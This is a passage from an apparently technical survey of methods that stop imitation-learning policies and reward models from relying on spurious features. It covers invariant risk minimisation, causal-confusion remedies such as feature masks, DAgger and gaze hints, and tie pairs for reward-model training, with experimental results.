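The full objective finds the predictor that ignores colour, but IRMv1 finds one that relies on colour even more than the predictor from ordinary training does. Its prediction of 0.96 is too high in both environments, and its prediction of 0.29 is too low in both. These errors cancel out, so no multiplier would improve the predictions overall, and the penalty is zero. The full objective rules out this predictor because $w$ can be any function, including one that corrects the two errors separately.

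When Kamath and colleagues reversed the colour correlation, so that colour predicted the label correctly only 10% of the time, the loss was 0.18 for the full objective, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for IRMv1. Adding environments doesn't solve the problem if colour still predicts the label well in them. IRMv1 switches to the right predictor only if colour is wrong at least 29% of the time on average.

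With neural networks trained on real coloured images in these proportions, IRMv1 lost its advantage over ordinary training but was not clearly worse, which does not quite match the theory. Its disadvantage became clearer when the network processed shape and colour separately, as the two-signal model assumes.

Even the full IRM objective can select a poor predictor if several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues construct a case with two invariant predictors. One has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the other's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50. If the training data contain only environments where the second has the lower loss, IRM selects it, even though its loss reaches 0.50 in others.

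### Why ordinary training is hard to beat

Limited data also cause problems, because measured correlations differ slightly between environments even when the true ones are equal. Kamath and colleagues give an example in which the digit predicts the wrong label 25% of the time in three environments, but the measured rates are 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%. If $\lambda$ is very large, these chance differences lead IRMv1 to reject the digit and always predict zero. If $\lambda$ is too small, IRMv1 still uses the colour.

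Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose $\lambda$. In the original coloured-digit experiment, $\lambda$ and other settings were chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, which an engineer would not know. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings at random instead, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than ordinary training on the original task. But picking the run with the lowest training objective produced a model that did worse than always predicting zero. So IRMv1 can find the right features, but it doesn't give the engineer a reliable way to tell which run found them.

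This helps explain a well-known benchmark result. Kamath and colleagues report that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared methods for generalising to new environments and found that ordinary training, with modern networks and data augmentation, performed as well as the best of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that the choice of $\lambda$ was often critical for IRM. Their comparison predates today's large robot and language models, so it does not show how invariance methods would perform on those. But it does mean that success on coloured digits is weak evidence of a benefit on natural data.

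### Imitating experts in several environments

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) applies the principle to behavioural cloning. An environment might be a hospital where doctors decide whether to put patients on a ventilator. An irrelevant condition may be common among ventilated patients in one hospital but not in another. The paper's method, ICIL, assumes that every observation combines a causal state, which determines the expert's action in the same way in every environment, with noise that behaves differently in each one.

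One network extracts the causal state and is the same for all environments. Others extract the noise, one for each environment. The training loss has five parts:

- The cloning loss makes the policy predict the expert's action from the causal state alone.
- An invariance loss trains the state so that a classifier cannot tell which environment it came from.
- A dynamics loss makes the state and the noise together predict the next observation, so that the networks don't discard information needed to describe what happens next.
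- A mutual information loss keeps the state and the noise independent of each other.
- An energy loss discourages actions that would lead to observations unlike the expert's, because the policy has no practice in those situations.

The invariance loss makes the state look the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires only that the relation between representation and label be the same. In the driving example, hazards vary much more in one environment than in the other, so a classifier could identify the environment from the hazard. The loss would then push the network to discard the real cause. ICIL rules this out by assuming that the causal state has the same distribution everywhere. This assumption is doubtful for hospitals, because some treat sicker patients than others.

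Bica and colleagues tested ICIL on intensive-care records, with 2,000 patients in each of three environments. They added artificial features that matched the doctor's decision 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other, so the opposite of each feature predicted the decision well in training. In the test environment, the features matched the decision 80% of the time. They compared ICIL with behavioural cloning and three other methods that learn only from recordings, each with and without the IRMv1 penalty.

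| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with IRMv1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 78.3% | 79.1% |
| RCAL | 79.0% | 78.9% |
| ValueDICE | 79.4% | 76.6% |
| EDM | 78.6% | 78.1% |
| ICIL | 85.5% | not tested |

The IRMv1 penalty made little difference or made results worse, which fits the benchmark result for image classifiers. ICIL did clearly better, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the invariance loss from the effects of ICIL's other parts. Accuracy here means agreement with the doctors, since nobody could test the policy's decisions on patients.

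In four simulated control tasks and games, ICIL also earned a higher average return than the other methods. For three tasks, the researchers added copies of some state variables, multiplied by 1 in one training environment and by 2 in the other, and tested with random multipliers between −1 and 1. For the fourth, an Atari game, they rotated the screen 10 degrees to the left or right in training and left it upright in the test. The IRMv1 penalty again generally did not help the other methods and made their training less stable.

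The researchers added all these spurious features themselves and designed them to vary between environments. Bica and colleagues acknowledge that ICIL needs at least two environments with different noise, and that they have no theoretical bound on its error in a new environment.

### Inferring a reward that several experts share

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations instead of copying the actions. An engineer can then train a new policy on that reward in changed conditions, such as on a heavier robot, where the expert's exact actions would no longer work. The common maximum-entropy version assumes that an expert produces trajectory $\xi$ with probability

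$$p(\xi) = \frac{e^{r(\xi)}}{Z}, \qquad r(\xi) = \psi^{\top}\varphi(\xi)$$

where $\varphi$ are features of the trajectory, $\psi$ are their weights and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the formula for a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, with the reliability constant set to 1.

Demonstrations from different experts usually go into one dataset. If most of them take the left-hand path to a goal, the inferred reward can favour the left-hand path as such. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, therefore treat each expert, or each group with similar habits, as an environment. They add the IRMv1 penalty to the loss, which for this model takes a simple form:

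$$\sum_{e} \left[ -\mathbb{E}_{e}\left[\log p(\xi)\right] + \lambda \left\lVert \mathbb{E}_{e}[\varphi(\xi)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\varphi(\xi)] \right\rVert^{2} \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_e$ is an average over expert $e$'s demonstrations and $\mathbb{E}_p$ is an average over the trajectories that the inferred reward predicts. The penalty is small if the two averages agree for every expert. When some experts go left and others go right, the averages can agree for every expert on a feature that records progress towards the goal, but not on one that records use of the left-hand path.

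They tried this on a grid where three groups of experts took different paths between the same two corners. The largest group supplied at least 40 times as many demonstrations as the smallest. Without the penalty, the inferred reward followed the recorded paths and partly failed to produce a sensible policy. With the penalty, the reward accounted for the different paths, which should make it more useful if one of them is blocked. Their evidence here is a visual comparison of reward maps.

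#### A penalty for adversarial imitation

Computing $Z$ requires summing over all trajectories, which is possible on a small grid but not for a walking robot. Adversarial imitation avoids this sum by training two networks against each other. A discriminator learns to distinguish the experts' movements from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce movements that the discriminator classifies as an expert's, using the discriminator's score as its reward.

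Any habit that sets the experts apart from the policy can raise this score, including one that has nothing to do with the task. Ovinnikov and colleagues keep the experts' data separate and apply IRMv1 to the discriminator:

$$\sum_e \left[\mathcal{L}^e_D + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}^e_D}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}^e_D$ is the discriminator's classification loss on expert $e$'s data and the policy's, and $w$ multiplies its output before the loss. They inferred rewards for five simulated robots, then trained new policies from scratch on robots with altered body mass. The table gives the true reward those policies earned with AIRL, one of the three adversarial methods tested. The smoothness penalty, a standard alternative, stops the reward from changing abruptly between similar inputs.

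| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Training with the invariance penalty worked better than training with no penalty on every robot, and the same was true with GAIL, another adversarial method. However, the smoothness penalty did about as well for Hopper and HalfCheetah, so much of the gain on those two robots may come from restraining the reward in any way. Each figure is an average over five training runs, which differed widely, with a standard deviation of 935 for Ant under the invariance penalty.

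The set-up also limits what the figures prove. The researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the best for each robot, but someone who has to infer a reward has no true reward to guide that choice. They also varied the demonstrations by adding random noise to a trained policy's actions, which is much simpler than the variation between people with different habits. The penalty had no significant effect while the original policies were still training against the discriminator, and helped only when new policies learned from the finished reward on altered robots.

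### When people want different things

Invariance methods assume that the label depends on its causes in the same way in every environment. Two drivers can break this assumption by having different styles. Suppose a cautious driver brakes with a force equal to the hazard and a bold one brakes half as hard, so the slope on the hazard is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Only a weight of zero passes the IRMv1 check for both drivers, so a policy that satisfied it exactly would never brake. A moderate penalty produces a compromise that brakes less than the average of the two drivers.

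Ovinnikov and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that all experts share the same true goal and differ only in preferences that don't matter to it. This is true on the grid, but it would be false for two couriers, one in a hurry and the other carrying glass. Speed and smoothness are both real causes of the couriers' behavior, but an invariant reward would tend to leave out both because each matters to only one courier. ICIL relies on a similar assumption about doctors. If one hospital starts ventilating patients at a lower oxygen level than another, the relation between oxygen and the decision differs between the hospitals, even though every doctor looks at oxygen.

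The same thing can happen with raters, even if they agree about what makes a good answer. Two groups might both care only about quality, but when one answer is better by a certain amount, the careful group chooses it 95% of the time and the hurried group 73%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the best weight on quality is then about 3 for the careful group and 1 for the hurried one, so quality fails the check. Noise in the driver's braking didn't cause this problem, because it left the slope at 1. To compare groups of raters fairly, an engineer would first have to estimate how reliable each group is.

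When groups' aims really differ, whether to keep only what they share depends on what the model is for. If one group likes detailed answers and another likes short ones, a reward that is invariant across the groups ignores how detailed an answer is. That might suit a model that gives both groups one style of answer, but it leaves out a preference each user has. A model that receives this preference as an input can take it into account.

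Comparing groups cannot remove a bias that they all share. If raters in every group equally favour answers that agree with the user, agreement is as invariant a predictor of ratings as correctness. Exposing this bias requires pairs of answers edited to differ only in whether they agree with the user.

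## What stops an imitator from using a spurious feature?

If the brake light and the pedestrian explain a driver's recorded actions equally well, a learner can't tell which to use by studying the same recordings for longer. Comparing several environments helps only if the link between the light and the driver's actions differs between them. Other remedies add information by letting the policy act, asking the expert more questions, controlling how each recording starts, or having someone point out what matters. They differ in the resources they require and in how much an engineer has to know in advance.

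### Trying out candidate policies

De Haan and colleagues treat the problem as a search for the right set of inputs. Each of $n$ features either causes the expert's action or doesn't, so there are $2^n$ possible sets, which is about a billion for 30 features. Nobody can train that many policies, so they train one network that can act as any of them. At each training step, a random mask $G$, which is a list of ones and zeros, switches off about half of the features, and the network predicts the expert's action from the rest:

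$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_G\left[\ell\big(f_\phi([X \odot G,\ G]),\ A\big)\right]$$

Here $X$ is the list of features, $A$ is the expert's action, $\ell$ is the cloning loss and $\odot$ multiplies each feature by its mask entry, which is one or zero. The network $f_\phi$ also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a feature that is switched off from one whose value is zero. After training, an engineer can get a policy that ignores the brake light by setting the light's mask entry to zero.

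To find the right mask, the method runs the policy for an episode under one mask, notes the total reward, and repeats this with other masks. A linear regression of reward on the mask gives each feature a score $w_i$. The method draws later masks with probability

$$p(G) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i w_i G_i\Big)$$

which switches on high-scoring features more often, and finally keeps the most probable mask. With 30 features, the regression estimates about 30 scores instead of comparing a billion masks. In return, it assumes that each feature adds to the reward separately, which could mislead it if two features are useful only together.

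When the inputs included the previous action, the search found the correct mask for both MountainCar and Hopper. Within tens of episodes, the reward approached that of an imitator trained without the previous action. Skipping the search and leaving every feature on after the masked training also helped, but much less. The adversarial method GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. It performed about the same with and without the previous action as an input, probably because it keeps comparing the policy's own behaviour with the expert's during training.

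For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers and masked those instead of pixels. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild an image from a short code and, in this version, to put independent properties of the image into separate numbers. The compression reduced the reward somewhat. In Pong and UpNDown, the masked policy did as well as a policy that used the same kind of code but never saw the printed digit. In Enduro, it did better than the policy without a mask.

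The search for a mask depends on each input representing a separate variable. If each input mixes position, velocity and the previous action, no mask can remove the previous action without also removing part of the position and velocity. When MountainCar's three inputs were rotated so that each mixed all three variables, the reward after 30 episodes was −145 instead of −137.

This method needs a reward, though only a single total per episode, and engineers who choose imitation often don't have one. It also has to run candidates to find out which are bad, which is dangerous in a car, though harmless in a video game.

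### Asking the expert again

Answers from the expert can replace the reward. The most informative questions are about situations where the masked policies disagree, such as a pedestrian in the road while the brake light is off. De Haan and colleagues run a mixture of the masked policies and ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches where the policies disagree most. They then score each mask by how well its policy predicts the expert's answers.

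Scoring masks by agreement with the expert also found the correct masks on MountainCar and Hopper, but it failed on the Atari games. The paper suggests that agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward. In Pong, for instance, a policy could agree with the expert on nearly every frame and still miss the ball. Mixing the inputs also hurt performance more than it did when masks were scored by reward. After 20 questions, MountainCar's reward was −165 instead of −140.

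The standard way to query an expert is DAgger, a method from 2011. It trains a policy on the demonstrations and lets the policy act. The expert then labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken. DAgger adds these labeled situations to the data, retrains the policy, and repeats.

The invented driving data show why this helps. On the 1,000 recorded moments, the policy that relies on the lamp makes 20 errors and the one that relies on the view of the road makes 30. Suppose the lamp policy then drives in a simulator for another 1,000 moments. It never brakes, although the expert says that 100 of these moments call for braking. Once the expert's answers are added to the data, the lamp policy is wrong at 120 of 2,000 moments, or 6%, while the road policy is still wrong at 3%, so training now favours the road policy.

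DAgger works even if nobody knows which feature is spurious, but it needs many answers from the expert. In de Haan and colleagues' tests with the previous action as an input, DAgger needed hundreds of answers on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to approach the reward of an imitator without that input. Their own method did better than DAgger with far fewer answers because it used them only to select a mask. Human experts may also find the questions difficult, since a driver watching a replay can't easily tell how hard they would have pressed the pedal.

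### Choosing how a recording starts

Even without a reward or further questions, an engineer can often control the state in which a recording begins. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses this control to find features that the expert ignores.

A few seconds into a recording, nearly all the things in the image are correlated with each other because they share the same past. But if the engineer picks the starting state at random, its correlations with later events must come from its effects. The method therefore checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically related both to the feature at the first moment and to one of the expert's next few actions. If no part is, the method masks the feature.

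One test was CartPole, where the expert moves a cart to balance a pole. The image included an added coloured square whose shade showed the previous action. The pole's starting angle affects the expert's push but is unrelated to the square's initial shade, so the method masks the square.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited recordings, the method does not mask a feature the expert uses. The proof assumes that the expert follows the same rule throughout, reacts within a set number of steps, and uses only features that reflect the true state. The method can still keep a spurious feature such as the cart's shadow, which passes the test because it moves with the cart, even if the expert never looks at it.

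In CartPole, the masked policy performed nearly as well as one trained with the square painted over by hand. In a version of Reacher, a gap remained, probably because the autoencoder had not separated the features cleanly. Both masked policies did much better than plain cloning. The method needs measurements of the true starting state and many expert recordings from random starts, so it suits a laboratory robot far better than, say, treating patients in intensive care.

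### Removing a known spurious feature

In the copycat problem, the engineer knows that the previous action is the spurious feature, but deleting it from the input is difficult because the images contain traces of it alongside information the policy needs. In 2020, Wen and colleagues proposed removing it from the network's internal representation instead.

An encoder $E$ turns the observation history into a representation $e_t$, and a second network $F$ predicts the expert's action $a_t$ from it. A third network, the adversary $D$, tries to recover the previous action $a_{t-1}$, and the encoder learns to make it fail. Since the present action is usually the same as the previous one, a representation with no trace of the previous action would be nearly useless for predicting the present one. Wen and colleagues therefore give the adversary the present action as well:

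$$\min_{E,F}\ \max_{D}\ \ \mathcal{L}\big(F(e_t),\, a_t\big) - \alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D(e_t, a_t),\, a_{t-1}\big)$$

The encoder now has to remove only the information about the previous action that the current action does not already reveal, because only that information helps the adversary. The full method also includes an information bottleneck, which penalises the encoder for each bit of information it passes on.

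On Hopper, the adversary without the bottleneck raised the reward from 293 to 683. But the policy's squared error on held-out demonstrations rose from 0.0009 to 0.0095, so selecting by held-out error would again have picked the worse policy.

Wen and colleagues compared the full method with those that interact with the simulator:

| Reward | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with history | 293 | 592 | 820 |
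| De Haan and colleagues' masks, 100 interactions | 145 | 474 | 714 |
| Adversary and bottleneck | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 queries | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

Knowing the spurious feature helped at least as much as 100 expert answers on these tasks, but on Walker2d, 1,000 answers helped much more. The masks did worse than plain cloning, which Wen and colleagues attribute to a failure to separate the features. Their own method did not yet significantly improve results on image inputs.

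### Hints from the demonstrator

A person who demonstrates a task knows more about its causes than their actions reveal. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, collect some of this knowledge with an eye tracker. They turn the recorded gaze into a map $g$ for each frame, which is bright where the person looked around that time. The training loss then compares this map with the activity of the image-processing part of the network, $\hat{g}$:

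$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\lVert \hat{g} - g \rVert^2$$

The network learns to respond to the parts of the image that the person looked at. It needs the gaze data only during training.

They tested this on 15 Atari games, with and without the previous action printed on the screen. Four of the games show how much the results varied:

| Game score | Cloning, nothing printed | Cloning, action printed | Gaze method, action printed |
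|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 1,652 | 991 | 1,602 |
| Qbert | 8,646 | 3,597 | 5,840 |
| DemonAttack | 734 | 263 | 437 |
| UpNDown | 5,662 | 4,270 | 4,274 |

Gaze made up for nearly all of the damage in Frostbite, less than half in Qbert and DemonAttack, and almost none in UpNDown. Averaged over all 15 games, it raised scores by 27% with the printed action and by 13% without it, so some of the benefit may come from better image processing in general. In a driving simulator, it improved on cloning by about 8%. The 179% figure in the abstract compares this method's gain with the gains of other methods.

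Gaze only identifies places in an image, so it helps little when the useful and the misleading information are in the same place. For example, a driver looks at the car in front, but the changing gap to that car also reveals the driver's own earlier braking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed for the copycat problem.

Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, ask the demonstrator to give hints deliberately. In their example, a robot learns to fetch a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. A policy that steers by the bowl fits the recordings as well as one that steers by the cup, but it fails when someone removes the bowl. To prevent this, the demonstrator sticks small printed markers on the relevant objects so that a camera can track their positions, and describes the task aloud while guiding the arm.

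One part of the network's representation has to reproduce the positions of markers that a person attached. The other part comes from images in which software has hidden everything the person did not mark or mention aloud. Another encoder then learns to produce the same representation from ordinary images, so the finished robot needs no markers or spoken hints. Users took less than 15 seconds to attach the markers. Dai and colleagues report that robots trained this way did better than those trained with existing methods, especially in new situations, and took less total time to teach.

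The last training step could reintroduce dependence on the bowl. If the bowl stands beside the cup in every ordinary image, the encoder can match the representation on those images by inferring the cup's position from the bowl.

### When the network learns the right fact in the wrong way

An experiment in *BPP* shows how serious this kind of failure can be. A simulated robot has to type the password 1112134 on a keypad whose layout changes every time. After a 1, the next digit may be 1, 2 or 3, so the robot has to remember how far it has got. *BPP* also trained the image encoder to predict the number of buttons pressed so far, which is exactly what the policy needs to know from its history.

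On new expert recordings, the encoder's accuracy at this task improved. On the robot's own runs, it fell from 86% to 18%, where guessing among the seven possible answers would give 14%. The policy's score, the share of buttons it pressed in the right order, fell from 56% to 19%. The encoder had evidently learned to count in a way that works only when a skilled person is typing. It might, for example, have used the rhythm of the operators' movements.

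The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and skilled operators make few of the mistakes a robot will make. On this view, changing the loss cannot make up for histories missing from the data.

The experiment shows that even a perfectly accurate hint can do harm, but it is weaker evidence against regularisation in general. It covers one task and one additional loss, and that loss encourages the encoder to represent more about the past, whereas Wen and colleagues' adversary removes information. Past-token prediction also adds a training objective, but in *BPP*'s own tests it raised success at swapping two mugs from 5% to 40%.

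Policies trained to predict chunks of 50 actions kept track of the task better on their own runs than policies trained to predict 10. They also scored higher, even when the robot carried out only 10 of the 50 actions before planning again. One likely reason is that the previous action predicts the next one well but the fiftieth poorly. Freezing the encoder after training it without history lowered the password score from 56% to 44%. Agarwal and colleagues found that freezing usually helped, with encoders trained on short histories and different tasks.

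### Keeping only the important frames

*BPP* proposes Big Picture Policies, a method that makes histories more alike by giving the policy only the current images and a few earlier keyframes, each showing an event that matters to the task. If a robot misses the sugar twice before getting a spoonful into the coffee, its full history looks unlike any demonstration, but its keyframes are the same as the expert's.

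An engineer describes the event in words, such as "a drawer is open". A vision-language model checks the camera images once a second and keeps the first frame of each event as a keyframe. The model takes three to five seconds to answer, so during training the policy receives keyframes only after a three-second delay.

The researchers compared four kinds of policy on a real two-armed robot:

| Task | Current images only | Plain history | Past-token prediction | Keyframes |
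|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search drawers for keys | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Sort and restack a puzzle (share completed) | 7% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

With plain history, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if it were replaying a demonstration. Past-token prediction helped most where past movements reveal the state of the task. It didn't help with the drawers, perhaps because the arm pulls away the same way whether a drawer was empty or the robot failed to grasp the keys. In the puzzle task, the keyframe policy and past-token prediction each finished only 2 of 18 attempts.

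When the researchers added more mug demonstrations, plain history first got worse and then caught up with keyframes. This supports their explanation, since enough data eventually cover the relevant histories. Keyframes may also give the policy less opportunity to copy its previous action, because the three-second delay means it rarely sees the recent frames that would reveal that action.

Keyframes also depend on a person to decide which events matter. When the vision-language model misclassified an empty-handed drop as successful, the robot pressed the "finished" button too early.

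### Changing what gets recorded

Engineers can also improve coverage by planning the recordings, as Xing and colleagues did when they filmed a third object with both cameras. For the marshmallow task, *BPP*'s operators emptied the target bowl only after every two or three recordings. If they had emptied it every time, the policy could have learned to stop as soon as it saw marshmallows in the bowl, without counting handfuls.

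Another option is to disturb the expert during recording, so that the data include recoveries from mistakes. This isn't always enough. Wang and colleagues' driving networks did worse with history even though, as de Haan and colleagues note, their training data included such disturbances.

### When the expert perceives more than the learner

All of these remedies assume that the learner's inputs contain the causes of the expert's actions. This assumption fails if, for example, a driver brakes because of a horn and the learner has only camera images. Pfrommer and colleagues distinguish such hidden confounders from visible spurious features and point to theoretical work on when imitation can still succeed.

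A hidden factor does no harm if it affects only the expert's action. Suppose a driver takes the left lane half the time out of habit. A learner that picks a lane at random gets the same results on average, even if one lane is faster. Now suppose the driver chooses the lane after hearing on the radio which one is blocked, and each lane is blocked equally often. The learner still takes each lane as often as the driver does, but it ends up in the blocked lane half the time.

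In general, copying how often the expert takes each action in each observed situation is enough if no hidden factor influences both the action and its result once the observations are taken into account. Demonstrations alone can't establish that there is no such factor. The theory assumes that the engineer already has the causal graph.

A policy's own previous actions can also become a spurious feature when a hidden factor persists. Suppose half of the recorded drives take place on ice that the driver can feel but the camera can't see. The driver takes all ten bends slowly on ice and at normal speed otherwise. A policy that receives the previous action as input has to guess at the first bend but can predict the driver's action at the other nine, so its error rate on held-out recordings is 5%. When the policy itself drives, it guesses at the first bend and then repeats that guess at the other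 nine, because the previous action indicated ice in the recordings. Half of its drives are wrong at every bend, so its error rate is 50%.

Collecting expert labels as in DAgger can correct this. The driver would label bends that the policy had approached at a speed set by its own actions, so the policy's previous action would no longer predict the correct one. The policy still could not sense the ice directly, but if the camera recorded the car sliding at the first bend, the policy could learn to slow down for the second.

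Some hidden factors only add errors to the expert's actions. For example, a pilot may try to correct a drone's sideways drift in full, but their hand sometimes pushes the stick to one side for several moments. A push to the right makes the drone drift right, and because the hand is still pushing right, the recorded correction to the left is too weak. If the earlier drift and the movement caused by the push each have variance 1, and successive pushes have a correlation of 0.5, least squares learns to correct only 75% of the drift.

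Instrumental variable regression can recover the full correction. It uses a quantity that affects the drift but is unrelated to the push, such as the drone's position before the push began. It then compares how the drift and the correction each vary with that quantity. According to Pfrommer and colleagues, the existing imitation method of this kind assumes that the hidden factor is purely additive noise correlated over time. The pilot's unsteady hand meets that assumption, but the ice does not, because the learner should imitate slowing down for it.

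## What stops a reward model from using a spurious feature?

A written answer is much easier to alter than a recorded drive. If a dataset has too few short good answers, software can shorten thousands of long ones. Many remedies for reward models therefore edit the training data, while others change the model or correct its scores.

### Pairs that neither response should win

The simplest edit creates a tie, a pair of responses with the same causal features but different spurious ones, such as a good answer and a padded copy of it. Each response wins half the time in training, so the labels favor neither.

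Let $d$ be the difference in spurious features and $\theta_s$ the weights that DPO has added to those features. The margin, $m = \beta\,\theta_s^\top d$, is the difference in implicit reward between the two responses. Averaged over both labels, the loss on a tie is

$$\ell = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

and its gradient with respect to the spurious weights is

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\big[\sigma(m) - \sigma(-m)\big]\,d = \frac{\beta}{2}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)d$$

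Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, which shrinks the margin. Since $\tfrac12\tanh(m/2)$ equals $\sigma(m) - \tfrac12$, the update is proportional to the gap between the predicted probability and 50%. If the model gives the padded copy a 73% chance of winning, the gap is 0.23. If it predicts 50%, both $m$ and the update are zero. Tied pairs don't directly affect the causal weights, which change only because DPO refits them to the ordinary pairs.

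The two-feature example of DPO shows how much this helps. Differences in quality and length had a correlation of 0.8, winners exceeded losers by 0.10 in both, and each feature got a weight of 0.11. With $t$ ties per ordinary pair and a mean squared length difference of $D$ within ties, the same approximation gives

$$w_s = \frac{2\,(\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{cs}\,\mu_c)}{\Sigma_{cc}\,(\Sigma_{ss} + tD) - \Sigma_{cs}^2}$$

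For $D = 1$, the weights are:

| Ties per ordinary pair | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.004 |

Ties also shrink a negative weight. In the case where DPO learned to penalise length, adding one tie per pair changes the weight from −0.44 to −0.12. An engineer therefore needs to know that length is spurious, but not whether the model overrates or underrates it.

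### Choosing which ties to add

Training with many ties takes more compute, and some ties have almost no effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and then train a new model on the ordinary pairs plus the best ties.

They measure reliance on spurious features by the "spurious energy":

$$E(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[(\theta_s^\top \Delta\phi_s)^2\right]$$

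Here $\Delta\phi_s$ is the difference in spurious features between the winner and loser of an ordinary pair. The energy is zero only if spurious features never affect the comparison. In the table above, one tie per pair reduces the energy by 93%.

Their more expensive selection rule estimates how much each tie would lower this energy:

$$A_j = \frac{\beta}{2N}\tanh\!\left(\frac{m_j}{2}\right)\big\langle \nabla_s E,\; K^{-1} d_j\big\rangle$$

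$N$ is the number of ordinary pairs, and $K$ describes how strongly those pairs resist a change in the spurious weights once the causal weights have adjusted. The $\tanh$ term is the strength of the push, and the bracketed term measures whether the push is in a useful direction.

Some ties do harm. Suppose a model overrates both length and formatting, and a tie compares a long plain response with a short, heavily formatted one. If the model prefers the formatted one, training on the tie lowers the weight on formatting but raises the weight on length. The net effect can be harmful, particularly if the ordinary pairs barely separate length from quality and so do little to keep the length weight from rising.

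When the ties have little total weight in training, their effects are additive, so choosing the ties with the largest $A_j$ is optimal. With more weight, similar ties partly duplicate each other, and this choice is no longer guaranteed to be exactly optimal.

Selecting the ties with the largest margins in either direction needs less computation, because it only requires scoring the responses. Moya and colleagues prove that, on average, no other rule based on margins alone does better if the differences $d_j$ are independent, follow a bell-shaped distribution and vary in the same way as spurious differences in the ordinary pairs. Under these conditions, the expected benefit of a tie with margin $m$ is proportional to $m\tanh(m/2)$, so a tie with a margin of 2 has about 12 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.5.

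In a log-linear model that met most of the theory's assumptions, the predicted effects of single ties had a relative error of 4.2% and the correct sign 99.8% of the time. When the spurious correlations were reversed, 100 ties chosen by margin gave the same accuracy as about 300 random ties. In a small neural network whose input was a scrambled mixture of the features, 500 chosen ties did better than 1,500 random ones.

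The tests on language models used two tasks. In the hotel task, each tie replaces seven irrelevant details of a hotel, such as its lobby size. In the other task, a safe response always beats an unsafe one and usually contains more blue diamond emojis, and each tie compares a safe response with a copy that has no diamonds. The table gives accuracy with the correlations reversed:

| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with large margins | All 2,000 ties |
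|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

Without any ties, Llama scored 30.5% on hotels and Qwen scored 12.7%. The Qwen figures come from a single run. The more resource-intensive rule did better than the margin rule on hotels with Qwen, scoring 66.2%, but it did worse on emojis with both models, so the extra resources brought little benefit.

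A model could also score well here by learning the opposite shortcut, such as preferring small lobbies. To rule this out, Moya and colleagues tested the models with the correlation removed. In that test, Llama's accuracy on hotels was 92.9% with 500 chosen ties and 85.7% with 500 random ones. Where the original correlation still held, using all 2,000 ties reduced Llama's accuracy on emojis from 96.1% to 92.6% but did not reduce it on hotels.

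Training a model on ties after it had already learned from the ordinary pairs worked better than training from scratch when there were few ties, but worse when there were many. On hotels with the correlation reversed, 100 ties gave 67.3% accuracy with continued training and 55.9% with fresh training. All 2,000 ties gave 80.2% with continued training and 95.3% with fresh training. After training on all 2,000 ties, the continued model was slightly more sensitive to the irrelevant details than before it saw any, so its higher accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the ties were removing the shortcut.

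### Editing the causes

Building these ties requires knowing which feature is spurious. Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues' *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), starts instead from the features that should matter. A language model lists the causal attributes of a good answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible, and the better version becomes the preferred answer in the pair.

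Such a rewrite often also changes spurious features. For example, a clearer explanation may be longer, so a reward model could learn from the pair to prefer longer answers. Crome therefore adds neutral pairs, which attach the same two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer addresses the new question, so the pair counts as a tie even though one answer is longer. Crome also makes neutral pairs from the original dataset. It keeps only the edited pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks incorrectly or with low confidence.

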